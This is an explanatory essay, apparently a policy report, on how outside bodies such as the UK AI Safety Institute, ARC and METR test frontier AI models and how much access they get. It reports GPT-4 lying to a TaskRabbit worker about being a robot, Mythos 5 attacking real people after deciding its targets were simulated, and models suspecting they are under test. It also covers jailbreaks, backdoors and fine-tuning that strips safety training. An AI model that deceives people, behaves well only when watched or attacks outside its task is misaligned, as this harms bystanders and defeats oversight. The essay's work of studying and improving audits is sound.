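The chair's statement is the only one of the four written on behalf of everyone in the session, and it is the weakest. It calls for external tests before and after release but includes no promise from any company to hand over a model. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding.

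The statement also gave each government the main responsibility for seeing that models "developed within their countries" had external evaluations, working with other governments "as appropriate". Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but OpenAI and Anthropic are American. Other governments kept the right to protect their citizens from models used in their countries, but the statement did not give them a right to test those models first.

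The governments planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be used, if they could do so safely. They didn't promise to publish the results.

At the summit, Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, which took over the Taskforce's work. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the institute would not certify models as "safe" or take responsibility for decisions to release them. A company could therefore release a model even if it did badly in the institute's tests.

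According to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a February 2024 news item about a Financial Times report, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were asking how long the institute's tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. By then, the institute had started testing models already on sale and had access to some unreleased ones, such as Google's Gemini Ultra.

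### Did the companies break their promise?

In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers hadn't let the institute test their models before release. The Center for AI Safety, one of the Taskforce's first partners, concluded in its AI Safety Newsletter that the commitments had "fallen through". Only Google DeepMind had shared models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it.

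Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, objected to companies "jumping through hoops" in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

Several commentators replied that nobody had shown that the companies made the commitment they were accused of breaking. They pointed out that the chair's statement contains no such promise and that Sunak had a political reason to overstate the summit's success. Others thought this was too lenient, because the companies hadn't publicly denied making the commitment and must have known that officials believed they had made it.

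The published texts support the first group on the narrow question of whether any company broke a commitment. If the chair's statement is the whole agreement, no company broke it by releasing an untested model. Doing so wouldn't necessarily have broken the June pledge either, since OpenAI and Anthropic could have provided "early or priority access" without sharing anything before release, and Meta wasn't part of that pledge.

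Still, it's hard to believe that ministers invented the commitments they described to Parliament. They probably had informal assurances from the companies, which the two sides may have understood differently. If so, the companies went against the spirit of what they had said. Politico's report would have been much easier to assess if the government had published a list of which models each company had agreed to share, and when.

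In its *Fourth progress report* (UK AISI, May 2024), the institute said it had tested one frontier model before release, as the Chancellor had announced in that year's Budget, but it didn't name the model or give any results from the test. It also reported "real engagement from the leading companies" on pre-deployment testing and said it would "share more in due course".

This account is consistent with Politico's. The one model may well have been Gemini Ultra, which would fit the report that only Google DeepMind had cooperated. "Real engagement" could mean anything from a finished test to a series of meetings. But unreleased models are secret, so the institute might have been testing others that it couldn't mention.

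On the same day the institute published its first test results, from an April exercise on models already available to the public. It had tested them for help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, for their ability to act on their own, and for the strength of their safeguards. Even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, defeated the safeguards. The progress report showed that the problem was common, but it didn't name the companies that had made the models, so customers couldn't use it to choose a safer chatbot.

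### The first published tests of unreleased models

Anthropic changed its practice within two months of Politico's report. When it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it revealed that it had shared the model with the institute before release, which MLex's *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* called a rare move. The institute had tested a nearly final version and passed the results to its American counterpart.

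A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that the institute had probably had only the shallowest access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper and had said that its methods for getting the model to stop refusing were internal. Google DeepMind, by comparison, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Anthropic's silence is fairly weak evidence, but if the post was right, the institute may have missed some of the model's dangerous abilities.

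The upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, was the first model that the British and American institutes tested together before release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe their methods and findings in a technical report of more than 40 pages, which includes the instructions that the American testers gave to the program that graded the model's answers. Other researchers could therefore look for mistakes in the method, which they couldn't do for the unnamed model tested earlier that year.

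MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that the two institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", so "joint" was a slight overstatement. The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards, but the institutes published only the American results for biology. Readers therefore couldn't compare the two institutes' findings on biology, where a second opinion might have been most valuable.

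The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* found "significant shortcomings" in the results for both biology and safeguards. The report came out four weeks after Anthropic began selling the model, so customers couldn't use the findings before the launch, though Anthropic could have. The institutes later tested OpenAI's o1 together as well.

### From testing to joint security work

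In 2025 the two governments' testers began working more closely with developers to fix faults. NIST (2025), the US institute's parent agency, reported in September that the two bodies had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems in their systems. Both companies then published accounts of their improvements.

For this work, the developers gave the testers what the British institute called "deep system access", as Whittaker reported in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. This was close to the "deep model access" that the Taskforce had claimed two years earlier. Deeper access helped the testers find faults. However, the public learned about many of the repairs from the companies, which have some control over how they describe faults they have already fixed.

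Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, noted that there were still no rules requiring developers to share their models for evaluation. By then, campaigners were complaining about Google DeepMind, the only company that had cooperated in early 2024. They worried that it was releasing new models in a way that avoided the safety promises it had made later in 2024.

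### The tests of Mythos

The most valuable test so far came in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

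Most outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claim, because they couldn't use the model even through an API. The claim was good publicity, since it implied that Anthropic had built a more powerful model than its rivals had. An outside test could therefore have embarrassed the company by finding that the model was fairly ordinary.

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The improvement was larger on simulations of a whole attack, where one mistake can ruin every later step. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, The Next Web later reported in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

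A month later the institute tested a newer version. It completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second one, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six on the first simulation could easily be chance. The success on the second simulation is better evidence that the newer version was more capable.

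The tests supported Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. They couldn't show how dangerous the model was in practice, because the institute couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended systems, as Quinn explained in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*. Few people could repeat the tests, because Anthropic decided who could use the model.

In July 2026, during a hacking exercise the institute ran as a test, a later model called Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. It attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or services they rely on. The institute published an investigation in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

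The investigators recreated the exercise in a simulation and questioned the model about what it was allowed to do. Mythos 5 often decided, for reasons that didn't hold up, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models, though it was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

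The findings were awkward for the institute as well as for Anthropic, because the attack had started in a government test. Publishing them gave other testers a reason to check how well their own exercises were isolated from the internet. It also showed that access to a developer's model didn't oblige the institute to keep quiet about bad behaviour.

### The White House intervenes

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without letting the British institute test it first. Anthropic did give access to comparable American organisations, The Next Web reported, citing the Financial Times, and didn't publicly explain the difference. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models, though it was at least the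 second if Politico's report about Claude 3 was correct.

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release just a week earlier, so the Mythos decision might have been an exception.

The lack of access soon looked more like a policy. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute wouldn't get to test them. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them.

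The Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before its partners received the models. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" and said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

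The security argument has some merit, because if a new model is good at finding flaws in software, the first government to get it has a chance to repair its systems before anyone else can use the model against them. But Britain is a close ally, and its institute had already handled Mythos Preview. A delay is also more harmful than it seems, because a test that starts after the launch can't influence the release.

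The request was broadly in line with the Bletchley statement, which had made each government responsible for models developed in its own country. Britain's institute relied on the cooperation of companies that were mostly American and had to consider what their own government wanted.

Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 paper on verifiable claims and later left OpenAI, had called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent". He thought the British institute had more capacity than its American counterpart, so leaving it out would make the testing worse overall. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent tests compulsory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more such decisions and called any British strategy that relied on the institute beyond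 the next two years "unserious".

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). American developers could again give the institute models before release without defying the White House, but they were still free to refuse.

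## Can an outsider settle a claim about a model with limited access?

Even when a developer gives testers access, it may not be enough to settle a claim. How much they need depends largely on whether the claim is positive or negative. A tester can show that a chatbot can write a convincing phishing email by getting it to write one, and black-box access is enough for that. Most claims about safety are negative, such as the claim that the chatbot can't or won't write such an email, and to show that, the tester would have to rule out every prompt that anyone might send.

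### What 3,000 safe answers prove

Testers who see no failures can still work out how common failures might be. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a share $p$ of queries. The chance that a randomly chosen query gets a safe answer is $1-p$, and the chance that $n$ such queries all do is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, statisticians reject any value of $p$ that would make this run of safe answers less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value they can't reject is the one for which

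$(1-p)^n = 0.05$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$.

| Safe answers, with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After 3,000 safe answers, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the model fails no more than once in a thousand queries, but that rate would allow 1,000 failures in a million uses. The real number may be zero, but this test can't show that. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester needs three million safe answers, and a person or a program has to grade them all.

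Even these figures depend on two assumptions. One is that the queries resemble real use. GPT-4 answered Chen and colleagues' sensitive questions far more often when the researchers put them inside a story than when they asked them plainly. Testing only the plain version would have given an accurate figure for plain questions but a very misleading one for determined users. People who want to misuse a model look for a prompt that works, then reuse it and perhaps share it, so a failure that is extremely rare in ordinary conversation may be all they need.

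The other assumption is that the model behaves the same way in tests as with customers. In 2023, the worry that it might not was mostly about future models.

### ARC's test of GPT-4

Before GPT-4's release, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) tried to establish that the model could not copy itself and gather resources without human help. According to OpenAI, ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account for a language-model API, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust.

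The full task was too long to test all at once, so ARC tested the parts it thought were hardest. For example, GPT-4 had to carry out a phishing attack on a particular person, install an open-source language model on a new server, and hide its traces on the server it was using.

ARC had early access to several versions of GPT-4, but it couldn't fine-tune any of them and never had the version that OpenAI released. Fine-tuning matters because developers train models to refuse some tasks or say they can't do them, whether or not they can. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Barnes explained how the team tried to make up for this. Sometimes GPT-4 produced several options and a person chose the most promising. At other times a person corrected a specific kind of mistake, such as an invented fact, to see whether the model would succeed without it. GPT-4 also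 had no good way to use the internet, so a person browsed on its instructions.

This help made the test more informative. A model that fails at a task alone may only need a better tool or prompt, but if it still fails after people have fixed its obvious mistakes, it probably lacks something more basic. GPT-4 could write a detailed plan for a phishing campaign, but the plan read more like a blog post warning potential victims, and it put sending the email before building the fake website the email linked to. Barnes said the team hadn't found ways to improve models much on such tasks.

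ARC concluded that the versions it tested were "ineffective" at replicating themselves. OpenAI called the experiments preliminary and said that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of the task. It also said that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the released model. The final version could take in more text at once and was better at solving some problems, and weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. ARC's finding therefore applies to certain early versions, with certain tools and without fine-tuning. It's reasonable evidence that the released model was some way from being able to copy itself, but it doesn't settle the question.

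The best-known result of the exercise was an example of something GPT-4 could do. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it shouldn't reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

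One such conversation is enough to prove that GPT-4 could deceive a person to complete a task, but not that it thought of hiring someone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit credentials and explicitly suggested hiring a worker. OpenAI's short account left this out, so readers could easily have credited the model with the whole plan. Even a positive result needs a full description of the test, or people will take it to prove more than it does.

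### Models that suspect a test

Barnes raised two doubts about relying on a model's good behaviour. Testers can try very few prompts compared with the number people will try after release. And a model might detect that it is being tested and give whatever answers would get it released.

The second possibility is now a practical problem. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 and reported the results in December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests a model's behaviour rather than its abilities.

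This doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved any differently as a result. A model's output can mention a possible test without that possibility changing what the model does. But testers who see good behaviour in such cases can't tell whether customers would see it too. Extra queries won't help. If a model behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test, the $3/n$ limit applies only to tests, and three million safe answers are no better evidence of what customers will see than 3,000.

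According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Apollo Research had already raised the possibility that the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 were due to the model suspecting it was being tested. Such a suspicion can also make behaviour worse, as seems to have happened when Mythos 5 mistook real targets for simulated ones.

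Test awareness also weakens one of the main arguments for black-box audits. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argued that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs, because it gives evidence about the system itself rather than the developer's description of it. That argument still holds, but their further claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice is hard to defend for a model that nearly always suspects a test.

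### The case for looking inside

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors should be able to study a model's internal workings and how the developer built it. (Three of the 21 authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from such access.) They first point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they must guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss the strange ones.

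Someone could train a model with a backdoor, so that it behaves normally unless the prompt contains a trigger, such as an odd string of characters. An auditor could send ordinary queries for a year without typing the trigger.

Casper and colleagues also point out that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, since language models often give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers.

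With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for prompts that cause harmful outputs. These searches often produce gibberish-looking strings that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. Some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who calculated such strings on an open model and then tried them on the closed ones. Black-box auditors can therefore get some of the benefits of white-box access, although an attack found on one model may not work on another.

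White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune a model, which ARC couldn't do. Researchers have shown that training on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a language model's safety training, so an auditor can fine-tune a model this way to look for dangerous knowledge that its refusals would otherwise hide.

Casper and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that looking inside a model can supply evidence that a fault is absent. They give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only look for pandering in conversations, but with white-box access, the auditor could check whether a user's stated politics can be detected in the model's activations. If no program could distinguish liberal from conservative users by the activations, the model could hardly be adjusting its answers to suit their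 politics.

That would be much stronger evidence than many conversations. But an auditor can only try some programs, and if they all fail, a better one might still succeed. Proving a negative is therefore still difficult, though less so. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

They also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system. For example, an auditor who knows that an unrepresentative group of people rated the model's answers knows which biases to look for. The developer's test results would show an auditor what the company had already checked, and so where to look next.

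### An auditor's reply

Some working auditors thought these were the wrong things to ask for. In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, rejected all five of the paper's criticisms of black-box testing. Her audits use all the available historical data, rather than invented queries, to see how a system treated people. In her view, an audit that shows a system treated black patients badly has done its job, and finding the cause is up to the engineers. She thought an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. She didn't care about flaws in a system's reasoning if it consistently passed a good set of tests for discrimination.

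This argument is strong for systems already in use. Historical records come from real use, so an auditor who has them needn't worry about whether the queries are realistic. The system also couldn't have behaved well just for the auditor, unless it had been acting all along as if it might be tested.

Evidence from outcomes is much weaker for the claims that worried ARC. An unreleased model has no customers, so there are no records of how it affected them. And if the harm is a successful attack with a biological weapon, the risk has to be assessed before the harm appears in the data. O'Neil asked whether a system was hurting people, while much of the debate about frontier models is about what a system could do in the future.

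### Can more data make up for less access?

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues compared different kinds of access in an "auditing game" where teams looked for a model's hidden objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho report in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to API access did not.

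The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. If it was mainly the data, a developer could help auditors a great deal without giving them access to the weights. One team's failure also can't prove that no team could have succeeded through an API.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor with little access to a model could compensate with more queries or more computing power. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it learned from, and how large it was, using size as a stand-in for computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. Higher levels added the probabilities or scores behind the answer, and then the activations in the model's hidden layers, the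 stages of calculation between input and output.

| What the probe had to do | Models tested | Result with final answers only | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Accurate with many queries and a large probe | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect when a developer passes off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another | 1,500 small classifiers | No better than guessing | Seeing the scores and hidden layers |
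| Detect a language model's lies | Four models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba | Fairly good, but different for each model | Seeing one hidden layer |

The first task, a simple fairness audit, supports O'Neil's view. The audit measures the difference between two groups' average results, which can be calculated from the model's outputs, so seeing the internals added little. More access reduced the probe's error by 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes.

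In the second task, the developer was dishonest. For example, an auditor might submit a loan application and the developer might send back the model's decision on a different, similar one. An auditor who sees only "approved" or "refused" can't detect the swap, and Goyal and colleagues found that changing the number of queries or the size of the probe didn't help. They scored detection on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. On average, seeing the raw score behind the decision added 0.08. Seeing the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input another 0.05.

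Black-box testing of a closed model relies on the developer's server to return the right model's real answer. Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 passed some requests to a weaker model, but an outsider would have found it hard to detect a company that did this secretly.

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used conversations in which someone had instructed a model to deceive. They counted a reply as a lie if the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probes scored 0.90 on average when trained on 3,000 conversations with no hidden layers, and 0.92 when trained on only 100 conversations with one hidden layer. With 3,000 conversations and one hidden layer, they scored 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing.

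Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and computing power can sometimes replace one another, and that companies and auditors could therefore bargain over all three. Their evidence is fairly thin. Data and computing power did best in the fairness audit, where access hardly mattered. In the manipulation task, they were useless without some access to the model's scores or internals. In the lie-detection task, on average, 30 times as many conversations didn't quite make up for lacking access to one hidden layer, although they did for Mistral's model. These results show only what the probes they tried could do, so someone might still invent a better probe that needs less access.

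The more useful lesson for regulators may be that auditors can learn a lot from limited access. A developer that let auditors read one hidden layer of a language model would reveal much less than if it shared the weights, and in this experiment auditors would have gained nearly as much from that layer as from all the layers tested.

However, Goyal and colleagues found that the lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on. The average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and as much data as possible. For one kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Extra data often made the probes worse on new kinds of lies, perhaps because they learned the peculiarities of one kind. An auditor with white-box access could therefore use a lie detector that does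 very well on familiar kinds of lies and still miss a model that deceives people in some other way.

Most outside auditors would also struggle to make up for limited access by spending more. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that soaring computing costs and the pace of AI development were putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models. Goyal and colleagues' largest lie-detection probe had only about 30,000 adjustable numbers. A probe that small costs far less than sending millions of long tasks to a frontier model.

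### How much access for which claim?

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Might suit |
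|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and replies, including the model's written reasoning; earlier checkpoints; a version not trained to refuse; filters that evaluators can switch off | Topics in the training data; the developer's standing instructions to the model; how well its safeguards work | At least 20 | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 | A large jump in ability |
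| AL3 | Also full access to activations and filters, and more flexible fine-tuning | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 | A model whose release depends on the results |

AL1 counts as black-box access, but it gives an evaluator far more than a paying customer gets. The version of the model without refusal training is especially valuable, because its failure at a dangerous task is some evidence that it lacks the ability, whereas a refusal from the ordinary version shows very little. ARC had to imitate some of this access by hand when it tested GPT-4.

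The token probabilities in AL2 solve part of the sampling problem. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of answering a particular question with a specific harmful sentence. An evaluator who can only sample would probably have to ask the question hundreds of thousands of times to see that sentence once. With access to the probability of every token, the evaluator can calculate that chance directly by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the sentence. This works only for prompts and replies the evaluator has thought of, so it wouldn't reveal an unknown backdoor.

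Evaluators usually got less than this in 2025. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, which is long enough to run existing tests but rarely long enough to design new ones or repeat those that go wrong. When METR wanted to know whether its findings fitted OpenAI's internal results, OpenAI assured it that the two didn't conflict, and METR had to take the company's word. According to the paper, no outside evaluator was known to have tried white-box methods on a closed model. It argued that companies could already offer AL2 without much risk to security.

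They also wrote that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", but they accept that token probabilities can partly make up for a short deadline, because evaluators then need fewer samples to get a precise result. Their disagreement with Goyal and colleagues is therefore smaller than it looks. Their example of a case where access can't be replaced is finding a backdoor, which is very hard to do through prompts and replies, even with the entire training dataset. Extra data and time help an evaluator measure something that shows up in a model's outputs, but they are a poor substitute for access when the fault rarely or never shows up there.

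Giving evaluators more time also has a drawback. Developers often keep changing a model until shortly before release, so evaluators who get 20 days may finish a thorough study of a version that customers will never use. If the developer then gives them the final version, they may have only a few days to check whether their findings still hold.

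## Who decides what outside testers may examine and publish?

The developer usually decides. Outsiders need its permission to see anything that customers can't, and it can attach conditions. Even testers with deep access may be unable to report what they find, or may not be allowed to look where the problem is.

| What the developer can control | How it can use this to limit scrutiny |
|---|---|
| Choice of testers | Pick people who are friendly, or who lack the skills to find much |
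| Scope | Rule out awkward questions, dates or models |
| Time | Leave too few days to design new tests or repeat old ones |
| Payment | Give more work to lenient testers |
| Confidentiality | Forbid testers to discuss what they saw |
| Redaction | Remove evidence from a report before it comes out |
| Terms of use | Suspend the accounts of researchers it never invited |

Most of these powers also have ordinary uses. A company has to keep its customers' data private, for example, and it can't let everyone who asks study an unreleased model.

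### The six criteria of November 2023

Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, set out what they thought outside scrutiny needed in order to work. (Bucknall and Trager were among the ten authors.) They had six criteria, whose initials spell ASPIRE:

- access to the model and to information about how the developer built it and how people use it
- a searching attitude, meaning that testers look for unknown faults as well as running standard tests
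- proportionality, so that riskier models get more scrutiny
- independence from the developer
- resources, including time, money and computing power
- expertise in the risks

They worried that bad scrutiny could be worse than none, because it would give people a false sense of security. Their main example was Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after its auditors failed to report years of fraud. The auditors weren't independent of the company's managers, had reasons not to criticise them, and followed formulaic standards.

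The second criterion was partly a response to the case of Volkswagen, which designed cars to meet emissions limits only while regulators were testing them. Standard tests of AI models are similarly easy to game, so Anderljung and colleagues thought good testers would behave more like scientists than auditors. They suggested setting several teams to work on the same model and paying more to those that exposed flaws.

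One 2023 proposal called for at least six months of outside testing before the release of any frontier model, about as long as GPT-4 had. Testing periods have since become shorter. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Drawing on earlier work by Deborah Raji and others, Anderljung and colleagues argued that independent scrutiny requires the developer to give up some control over four decisions: who the testers are and how they are paid, what they study and how, what access they get, and what happens to their findings. Access may matter most, because whoever grants it has "de-facto veto power" over the whole exercise. Even if a company can't edit a critical report, it can decline to invite the testers back.

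The White House commitments of July 2023 named some risks to test for but otherwise left these decisions to the companies.

Two of the criteria are in tension. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to supply enough money and computing power for the testing, but they also warned that a developer who controls testers' pay can put pressure on them. They proposed conflict-of-interest rules to deal with this, along with limits on "unreasonable" confidentiality agreements, and a regulator would have to enforce both.

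### Protecting researchers who weren't invited

Many people find faults in a model by using the released product, and they need the company to tolerate their testing more than they need its help. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and seven other researchers, including Kapoor and Narayanan, asked AI companies to promise such people a "safe harbour". They published the proposal with an open letter through the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University.

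The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited research needed to find faults, such as trying to bypass a model's safeguards. The companies had written these rules to stop criminals and didn't always enforce them. But a researcher who broke them could lose their account, often without a formal appeal, and then couldn't use it for other research on the same model.

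Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary promises. One was a legal safe harbour, under which a company wouldn't sue researchers who acted in good faith and followed established rules for reporting faults. In the United States, the main legal risks came from a section of copyright law on getting round technical protections and from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

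Under the technical safe harbour, the company also wouldn't suspend these researchers' accounts. Without this promise, a researcher might be safe from a lawsuit but still unable to finish the study.

A survey of company policies included with the proposal found that OpenAI, Google and Meta already offered some legal protection for security research. At most companies, this covered only traditional problems such as unauthorised access to accounts, not getting a chatbot to produce racist abuse or dangerous advice. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so researchers couldn't know in advance whether they would be protected.

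Two companies went further. Cohere permitted "intentional stress testing" and adversarial attacks if researchers reported what they found, but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI saw an early draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Neither policy was entirely clear about which activities it protected.

A criminal could claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answered that protection would depend on obeying the law and the reporting rules, which a court could check afterwards. Checking afterwards works for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a company that sees someone asking a model for help with a poison has to decide immediately whether to suspend their account. Longpre and colleagues accepted that some projects might need approval in advance, and wanted independent third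 parties to help with these decisions.

Safe harbours would make it much easier to produce findings that other people can challenge, because researchers could publish results that embarrassed a company, and others could repeat the tests. Safe harbours wouldn't help anyone examine an unreleased model or a company's internal records.

### The argument for a trusted intermediary

For that material, developers have increasingly turned to an outside body that sees the evidence in private and publishes its conclusions. The argument for this arrangement has three premises:

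1. It would be dangerous to publish everything.
2. A competent outside body can check the evidence in private.
3. The public can rely on that body's verdict.

In October 2026, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* that it wanted to be accountable to the public but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help "malicious actors" or was commercially sensitive. It said it would instead give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions".

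The intermediary has usually been METR, the non-profit that grew out of ARC's evaluations project. Its work for the public on Anthropic and OpenAI in the second half of 2026 is a good test of all three premises.

### Is it dangerous to publish everything?

Some of what outside testers find should surely be withheld. A list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, for example, would be useful to people who want to misuse it. But companies also withhold information that has little to do with misuse, and it can be hard to tell why they are withholding something.

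From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time staff worked on the study, holding some fifteen interviews and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate and wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

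Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic can have a safety reason for redacting information that would help other developers speed up their work. If AI is advancing dangerously fast, sharing that information with all of them would be reckless. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors. OpenAI gave both reasons for withholding details about GPT-4 in 2023, and readers are no better able to tell now which one explains a particular omission.

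Defenders of the arrangement can reply that a company has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

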